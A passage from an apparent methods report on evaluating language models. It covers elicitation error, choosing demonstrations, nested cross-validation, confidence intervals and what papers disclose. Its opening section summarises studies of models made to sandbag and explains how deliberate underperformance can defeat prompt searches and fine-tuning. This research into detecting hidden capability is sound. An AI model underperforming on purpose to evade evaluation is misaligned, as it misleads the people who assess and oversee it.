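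Newer tests show that no method is reliably the best. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four open models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by giving wrong answers, and then tried to recover the right ones. The table shows accuracy on MMLU in percent. The fine-tuning column is for LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The last column shows the elicitation error of the five-example prompt, in points, relative to the best method the researchers tried.

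| Model | No help | Five examples | Fine-tuning | Best method | Elicitation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 57.1 | 76.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 | 63.7 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 74.5 | 76.8 | 56.8 |

Five examples nearly solved the problem for Qwen, did little for Llama and made Mistral worse. The best results all involved a new method, which finds the parts of the network whose connections weaken most during sandbagging. Niyigaba and colleagues either switched those parts off or retrained them. The errors in the table are minimums because a better method may exist.

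Guessing on a test with four options gives 25% on average, but Llama scored 16.5% and Mistral, when given examples, scored 15.6%. A model that scores this far below chance must often be able to distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, unless the scoring program is failing to read its answers.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models that Hofstätter and colleagues had trained, for a 2025 study, to hide an ability. On two password-locked models, a prompt with five examples scored 51% and 58%, while fine-tuning with LoRA scored 21% and 39%. LoRA scored higher on two "circuit-broken" models, which hide the ability by disrupting the model's internal activations, with 55% and 34% against 27% and 28% for five examples. Fine-tuning may have done poorly on the password-locked models because there were few training examples. Niyigaba and colleagues compare runs that include some with only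 four and sixteen examples, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred on multiple-choice questions.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a method that works on a model's activations recovered 94% and 99% of the hidden ability in Hofstätter and colleagues' password-locked Mistral models, but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. Across eleven locked models, the method matched fine-tuning, which the paper still describes as the most reliable method that changes a model's weights.

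These results show how deliberate underperformance can defeat a prompt search. The search works only if a model does about as well as each prompt allows. If a model does badly whenever it recognizes a test, the same artificially low limit can apply to its scores on every candidate prompt, and trying more prompts won't help. The scores may even be close together, which would make the measurement look dependable.

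Redwood Research gives two conditions for fine-tuning to remove such behavior. The model must also underperform on the training items, and the training must penalize it for doing so. The first condition can fail if the model underperforms only on a few important tasks that the training set doesn't include. Classification with trustworthy labels easily meets the second condition, since every wrong answer raises the loss. That condition is much harder to meet when people can't tell which answers are right.

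*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that it may be easier to get full performance from password-locked models, whose sandbagging is artificial, than from models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Good results on locked models therefore show that a method can work, but they don't measure how far off an ordinary evaluation could be.

### What published evaluations disclose

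Readers can judge a paper's elicitation error only if they know how the researchers ran the model, and most papers leave out much of this information. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited evaluations of language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and some other fields. A search of an academic database found 112,303 candidate papers from January 2022 to April 2026. A language model read the titles and abstracts, kept 18,574 papers that met the criteria, and read the full text of the 4,766 for which it was available.

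Authors disclosed prompting strategy more often than any other setting, in 71.9% of the full texts where it applied. Of the papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on; the figure for abstracts was 2.2%. Of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to them. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied, though this share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those published in 2026.

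Many papers also tested outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor compared each paper's strongest model with the best one available at the time, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about AI in general. A reader who takes such a paper as evidence of what AI can't do may be relying on results from an old model and a weak prompt.

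The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of full-text papers gave the date of the evaluation. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it took place 180 days before publication. Other assumptions give medians from 3.8 to 14.8 points, and the median for papers that state a usable date is 3.5. The full texts aren't a random sample, since they overrepresent medicine and education. The coding also relies mostly on one language model, which Gringras and Salahshoor checked against 231 papers that people had labelled.

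The audit records whether a paper describes its prompting strategy, not whether the strategy was good, and this is its most important limit for example selection. Gringras and Salahshoor list the choice of in-context examples among the things they couldn't judge. A paper that reports "five-shot prompting" passes this part of the audit even if it used one unlucky set of five examples. The audit also doesn't show that any particular conclusion would change with better prompts or a newer model.

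### How much effort is enough

Under current guidance, how much effort to put into prompting depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It advises evaluators always to score different models' answers in the same way, but to decide whether to give the models the same prompt based on their goal. If evaluators want to know what a model is capable of, they learn little from a prompt that works poorly for it.

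NAAIMES says evaluators seeking an upper bound may need to revise their prompts repeatedly and should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also warns that elicitation can miss abilities or overfit, two errors that correspond to the two brackets in the formula for elicitation error. For evaluations of typical performance, the result should reflect how the model would perform in practice. NAAIMES does not settle whether less resource-intensive versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

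The document builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on that draft until March 31, 2026, and noted that consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute matches its effort to the people who might misuse a model, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against leaked test data and share failed attempts as well as successful ones. They cite research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Shah and colleagues add that a bad actor may try much harder than the developer did, so they give the people testing a model's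 safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of those safeguards.

For random searches, it is possible to calculate how much of an advantage an evaluator needs. Suppose the evaluator tries $r$ times as many demonstration sets as an adversary, both draw from the same pool, and both can tell which set is best. The best set overall is equally likely to be any of those drawn, so the adversary has it with probability

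$$\frac{1}{1+r}$$

If an evaluator and an adversary put in equal effort, the adversary does better half the time. If the evaluator puts in ten times the effort, the adversary does better only 9% of the time. But if 20 adversaries search independently and the evaluator puts in ten times the effort of each one, at least one adversary does better 67% of the time. So a team that searches hard enough to represent one attacker still can't represent the public.

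Such a loss is usually small if the adversary uses the same method. With a standard deviation of 2.3 points between example sets, going from 100 random sets to 1,000 raises the expected best score by only 1.7 points. After about 100 prompts, an evaluator will usually learn more by trying a different method than by extending the search. Switching from five examples to fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the underperforming Llama-3.3-70B by 54 points. But the same switch would have lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16 points, so it is worth running both methods and keeping the better confirmed score.

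## Designing and reporting the measurement

An evaluator can measure both ends of the range with one set of labelled items, provided they never score a prompt with the same labels they used to choose it.

### Splitting the labels

Before running the model, the evaluator fixes everything except the demonstrations: the model version, instruction, label words, method of reading answers and metric. They also fix the number of demonstrations, the way of generating candidate sets and the search budget. The measurement then has four steps:

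1. Remove duplicates and split the items at random into a pool, a development set and a test set, with similar class shares in each.
2. Draw random demonstration sets from the pool.
3. Score every candidate on the development set and write down the winner.
4. Run the winner once on the test set, along with the zero-shot prompt and the random sets.

The winning example set has to be on record before step 4 so that the random sets' test scores can't influence the choice. Testing it only once also rules out returning to the search after a disappointing result, which would turn the test set into a second development set.

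Every random set of demonstrations should be scored on the same items. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, drew ten sets of 15 demonstrations with no example in common. It then removed all 150 examples from the evaluation data and scored every set on what remained. Drawing the demonstrations from a pool separate from the evaluation data also keeps the items the same for every set.

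The evaluator also needs a rule for answers that match no label. Li and Long counted them as errors in their Banking77 experiment. Such answers made up 0.73% of Qwen's outputs and 0.10% of GPT-4.1-mini's, too few to matter, but a model that often breaks the format could lose many points under this rule.

A different development set might have produced a different winner. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) repeated its prompt comparisons with different random seeds. Even with 200 examples per comparison, the prompt that won most often typically won no more than 60% of the time. Calling the winner "the chosen set" is therefore safer than calling it "the best set".

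### Nested cross-validation for small datasets

With only 100 labelled items, a three-way split leaves too few in each part. Nested cross-validation reuses the items instead. Its inner loop chooses demonstrations, and its outer loop scores them on items the inner loop never saw. It could work like this:

1. Divide the 100 items into five outer folds of 20.
2. Set one outer fold aside, and divide the other 80 items into four inner folds of 20.
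3. Draw 25 candidate sets from one inner fold and score them on the 60 items in the other three. Do this for each inner fold in turn, which gives 100 candidates.
4. Keep the candidate with the largest lead over zero-shot accuracy on the same 60 items. (Raw scores wouldn't be comparable, because candidates from different folds face different items.)
5. Score that candidate on the 20 items set aside in step 2.
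6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other outer folds, and average the five scores.

No prompt is tested on its own demonstrations. Step 3 draws demonstrations from the smaller part of the data and scores them on the larger, the reverse of ordinary cross-validation, because a demonstration set needs only a few items while comparing candidates takes many. The whole procedure needs about 30,000 queries.

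Varma and Simon (2006) showed in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* that cross-validation without the outer loop can underestimate a tuned classifier's error. They generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and no real difference between the two classes, so no classifier could do better than 50% error. They then tuned two kinds of classifier by ordinary cross-validation and recorded the lowest cross-validation error. This error was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets for one kind of classifier and on 38% of them for the other. Adding an outer loop brought the estimates close to the error on fresh data.

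Their condition is that each round must repeat every step that uses labels. For demonstrations, these steps include shortlisting examples, deciding how many to use and rewriting the instruction after reading the model's mistakes. Doing any of these on all 100 items beforehand brings the inflation back.

The result describes the selection procedure rather than any particular prompt, since the five rounds will probably pick five different sets. An average of 78% means that choosing demonstrations this way with 80 labelled items gives about 78% accuracy. To get a prompt to use, the evaluator runs the inner loop on all 100 items, and the resulting prompt has no test score of its own. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove something similar for ordinary linear regression, where cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than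 it estimates the error of the model actually fitted.

The five fold scores also aren't independent, because an item that scores one round's winner helps to choose the winners of the other four. The usual margin of error ignores this and can be too small. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that supposed 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. For 100 items at 80% accuracy, that factor would turn ±7.8 points into about ±12.5. Choosing demonstrations may be more stable than fitting 1,000 coefficients, so the right factor here could be smaller. (Bates and colleagues call their own remedy "nested cross-validation" too, but it is a different method, for estimating the width of the interval.)

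### Cross-fitting an oracle

Cross-fitting is a simpler way to use the same labels for both choosing and scoring. The evaluator divides the items outside the pool into halves A and B, finds the best demonstration set on A and scores it on B. They then swap the halves and average the two scores. With 800 items, each choice uses 400 labels and the final score uses all 800. As with nested cross-validation, the average may combine scores from two different demonstration sets.

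Atri and Luo (2026), in *Expanding LLM Reasoning*, show how much selecting and scoring on the same samples can inflate a result, although they studied mathematics, science and coding problems rather than classification. They restarted a model's written reasoning from each intermediate step and looked for the steps that most often led to a correct answer. When they used the same eight continuations to select and score the steps, the selected steps beat random ones by 14.25 points. When they used four continuations to select and the other four to score, the advantage was 4.25 points. Part of the drop may come from selecting with half as many continuations, but most of the original advantage was probably luck.

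A larger comparison used two samples of continuations for each restart point and swapped their roles. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the oracle's restart points beat the best simple position-based rule by 2.75 points in one direction and 2.48 in the other. The close agreement suggests that a small real advantage remains.

Their split divides repeated answers to the same problem, so the selection still depends on knowing that problem's solution. An evaluator could split answers the same way for a per-item oracle by running each demonstration set several times on each item. This would remove lucky answers but not steering toward the true label, which the search for wrong labels measures. At temperature zero it would remove almost nothing, because the runs would nearly always give the same answer.

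### A worked report

Suppose an evaluator splits 1,000 labelled items into a pool of 200, a development set of 300 and a test set of 500. They draw 100 random sets of eight demonstrations and also use these sets as the candidates for the search. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | Labels used to choose | Accuracy on the 500 test items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | 72.4% | ±3.9 |
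| 10th percentile of random sets | none | 71.0% | |
| Mean over random sets | none | 74.6% | ±3.0 |
| 90th percentile of random sets | none | 78.2% | |
| Set chosen on development data | 300 | 80.0% | ±3.5 |
| Highest test score of any set (inflated) | 500 | 81.6% | none |

Running all 100 sets on 800 items, plus the zero-shot prompt on the test set, takes 80,500 queries. This is practical for short texts. Li and Long ran 87,040 prompts on Qwen2.5-7B in 11 minutes with nine parallel jobs on H100 chips, and made 52,224 calls to GPT-4.1-mini in 18 minutes.

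The interval for a single prompt comes from the standard formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for language models:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 500$, this gives ±3.5 points, or 76.5% to 83.5%. With $n = 200$, it gives ±5.5 points. The formula is unreliable for small samples and scores near 100%. If a prompt gets all 20 test items right, the formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses throughout, would run from 84% to 100%.

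These intervals are too narrow when test items are related. If several test messages come from the same conversation, a model that misclassifies one may misclassify them all. Miller proposes calculating the standard error from groups of related items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The last row is in the table only to show the effect of choosing on the test data. If any two sets disagree on 15% of items, the earlier formula gives an inflation of about 1.4 points in that row's score of 81.6, so the set that produced it may be no better than the chosen set. The chosen set's score on the development set, say 82.0%, is inflated for the same reason. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* warns against reporting such a score as the final model's performance.

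A per-item oracle needs its own line and a clear label. *Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of changes to a model's internal activations, does this well. It labels its per-item oracle "Upper bound only" and separately reports results for one setting chosen on training data and for a learned rule that picks a setting for each item.

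Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Scoring each question by that probability gives a variance of 1/12 per question. At temperature zero, every score becomes 0 or 1, and the variance triples to 1/4. However, scoring by probability measures the expected accuracy of answers sampled from the model's probabilities, which can differ from the accuracy of its most probable label, so a report should state which one it uses.

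### Comparing prompts on the same items

In the example, the chosen set beats zero-shot prompting by 7.6 points. Combining the two errors as if the scores came from separate samples gives an interval of ±5.3 points. But both prompts were tested on the same 500 items, so a paired comparison can remove the shared variation by using only the items on which their results differ.

Let $b$ be the number of items that only the chosen set gets right, and $c$ the number that only the zero-shot prompt gets right. The standard error of the difference is

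$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b = 66$ and $c = 28$, the difference is 38 items out of 500, or 7.6 points, with an interval of ±3.7. McNemar's test, in the form that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* gives, checks whether such a difference could be chance:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{37^2}{94} = 14.6$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 406 items on which the prompts agree don't enter the test statistic. Readers can check a calculation like this only if the evaluator publishes the result for every item, or at least $b$ and $c$.

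The same test can compare two models, each prompted with its own chosen examples. A significant result means that one model with its prompt beats the other with its prompt. The other model might win if the evaluator ran both searches again, so a general claim about the models requires repeating both searches several times with new splits.

Comparing many models also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Six models make 15 pairs, and if the 15 tests were independent and all the models equally good, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false difference at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores. This method gives Miller's paired result for two language models and extends to any number. The paper applies it to six open models on 1,497 exam questions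 and shows that ranking claims need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

### More items or more demonstration sets

Adding test items doesn't reduce the error from variation between prompts, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Intervals that ignore this variation keep shrinking around one prompt's score as the number of items grows, so they miss the true value more often.

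A simplified version of Messing's formula applies to demonstration sets. The variance of a mean over $R$ random sets and $N$ items is about

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{set}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{mix}}^2}{NR}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ is how much items differ in difficulty, $\sigma_{\text{set}}$ is how much sets differ in accuracy, and $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$ covers effects peculiar to one set on one item. In the worked example, the true accuracies of the sets have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The intervals for the model's average accuracy would then be:

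| Random sets | Test items | Queries | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | ±6.2 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | ±5.0 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | ±3.4 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | ±3.0 |

With 5,000 queries, testing ten example sets on the same 500 items estimates average performance much better than testing one set on 5,000 items, and it uses a tenth of the test labels. Going from ten sets to 100 barely improves that estimate, so the extra sets are mainly useful for estimating percentiles and searching for the best set.

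The best balance between questions and wordings changes when prompts differ less. In Messing's test on MMLU, four wordings of the prompt scored between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt effects accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. The best plan was to use all the available questions before adding wordings. The worst was to ask every question three times with the same prompt, which produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same number of calls. A small pilot run can show how much the prompts differ.

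### Estimating the distribution from fewer queries

Scoring 100 demonstration sets on 500 test items takes 50,000 queries, but the evaluator can run a fraction of them and estimate the results of the rest. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this, called PromptEval, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. They developed it for prompt wordings, but the same mathematics works for demonstration sets.

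PromptEval borrows a model from educational testing. Each prompt $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$, each item $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the chance of a correct answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

The evaluator runs a small sample of prompt-item pairs, chosen so that every prompt and every item appears about equally often. The evaluator then fits the prompt qualities and item difficulties to the results and uses the formula to predict the missing results. Each prompt's estimated accuracy combines its observed and predicted results, and these estimates together give the distribution of accuracy across prompts. On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the percentiles of this distribution for 100 prompt wordings, using about as many queries as it normally takes to evaluate two.

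One suggestion is to use the median for typical performance, the 5th percentile for a user who knows little about prompting, and the 95th for an expert. Unlike the maximum, the 95th percentile doesn't rise with the number of prompts tried.

The basic formula assumes that a better prompt is better on every item. This is doubtful for demonstrations, which can push a language model toward one label, making positive reviews easier to classify and negative ones harder. Fitting the formula separately for each class might help. Another sensible step is to run a few demonstration sets in full and compare their real scores with the estimates.

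Later methods use PromptEval's published results, which cover 15 open models and 57 subjects. *N$^2$* (2025) recovers missing distributions, even when 30% are missing, by finding models and subjects with similar results. This could save queries for an evaluator who tests many models on related tasks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) calculates a range of plausible ranks for each model, based on variation between either prompts or questions.

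Neither PromptEval's percentiles nor these extensions correct the score of a prompt that won a search. If the evaluator runs every prompt on every item, PromptEval's highest estimate is the winning prompt's score on the same items used to choose it. SIREN, proposed in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, addresses this problem. After an automatic search has settled on a shortlist, SIREN repeatedly splits the items into one part for choosing the best prompt and another for scoring it, and includes the choice of winner in the margin of error.

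*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) follows a 2025 method called ReliableEval and gives models up to ten rewordings of each question, for a total of 2,131 prompts for 222 questions, so the average doesn't depend on one wording. The equivalent for demonstrations is to draw several random sets for each item.

### What to disclose

Li and Long end with a checklist for anyone who wants to rely on a chosen prompt's score. It asks which data went into the prompt, how many alternatives the search tried, and whether any labelled items remained untouched throughout. For a range of accuracies, a report should cover the following:

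- **Labels.** State how many labels went into the pool, the development set and the test set. The chosen set in the example has eight demonstrations, but finding it took 500 labels.
- **Candidates.** Give the number of sets tried and say whether the list was final before scoring began. Include abandoned searches.
- **Rounds of editing.** Say whether anyone read the model's mistakes on the development set and then changed the instruction, the label words or the pool, and how often.
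- **Model and settings.** Name the exact version, the date of the run, the temperature, any reasoning mode and the rule for unreadable answers. Providers can change the model behind an unchanged name.
- **Class balance and metric.** If 90% of messages are harmless, a prompt that always answers "harmless" scores 90% accuracy. Accuracy for each class, or an F1 score averaged over classes, exposes this.
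- **Duplicates.** Li and Long note that text collected from the web often contains near-copies. If a test item's near-copy is in the pool, the model can repeat its label, and retrieval by similarity is very likely to find it. Removing exact matches isn't enough, so the evaluator should also check each test item's closest matches in the pool.
- **Test items in the training data.** Public datasets such as AG News are older than the models, which may have seen the test items with their labels. This could raise every score in the table, including zero-shot accuracy, and make demonstrations look less useful than they are. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, but they can collect some test items written after its training ended and report those scores separately.
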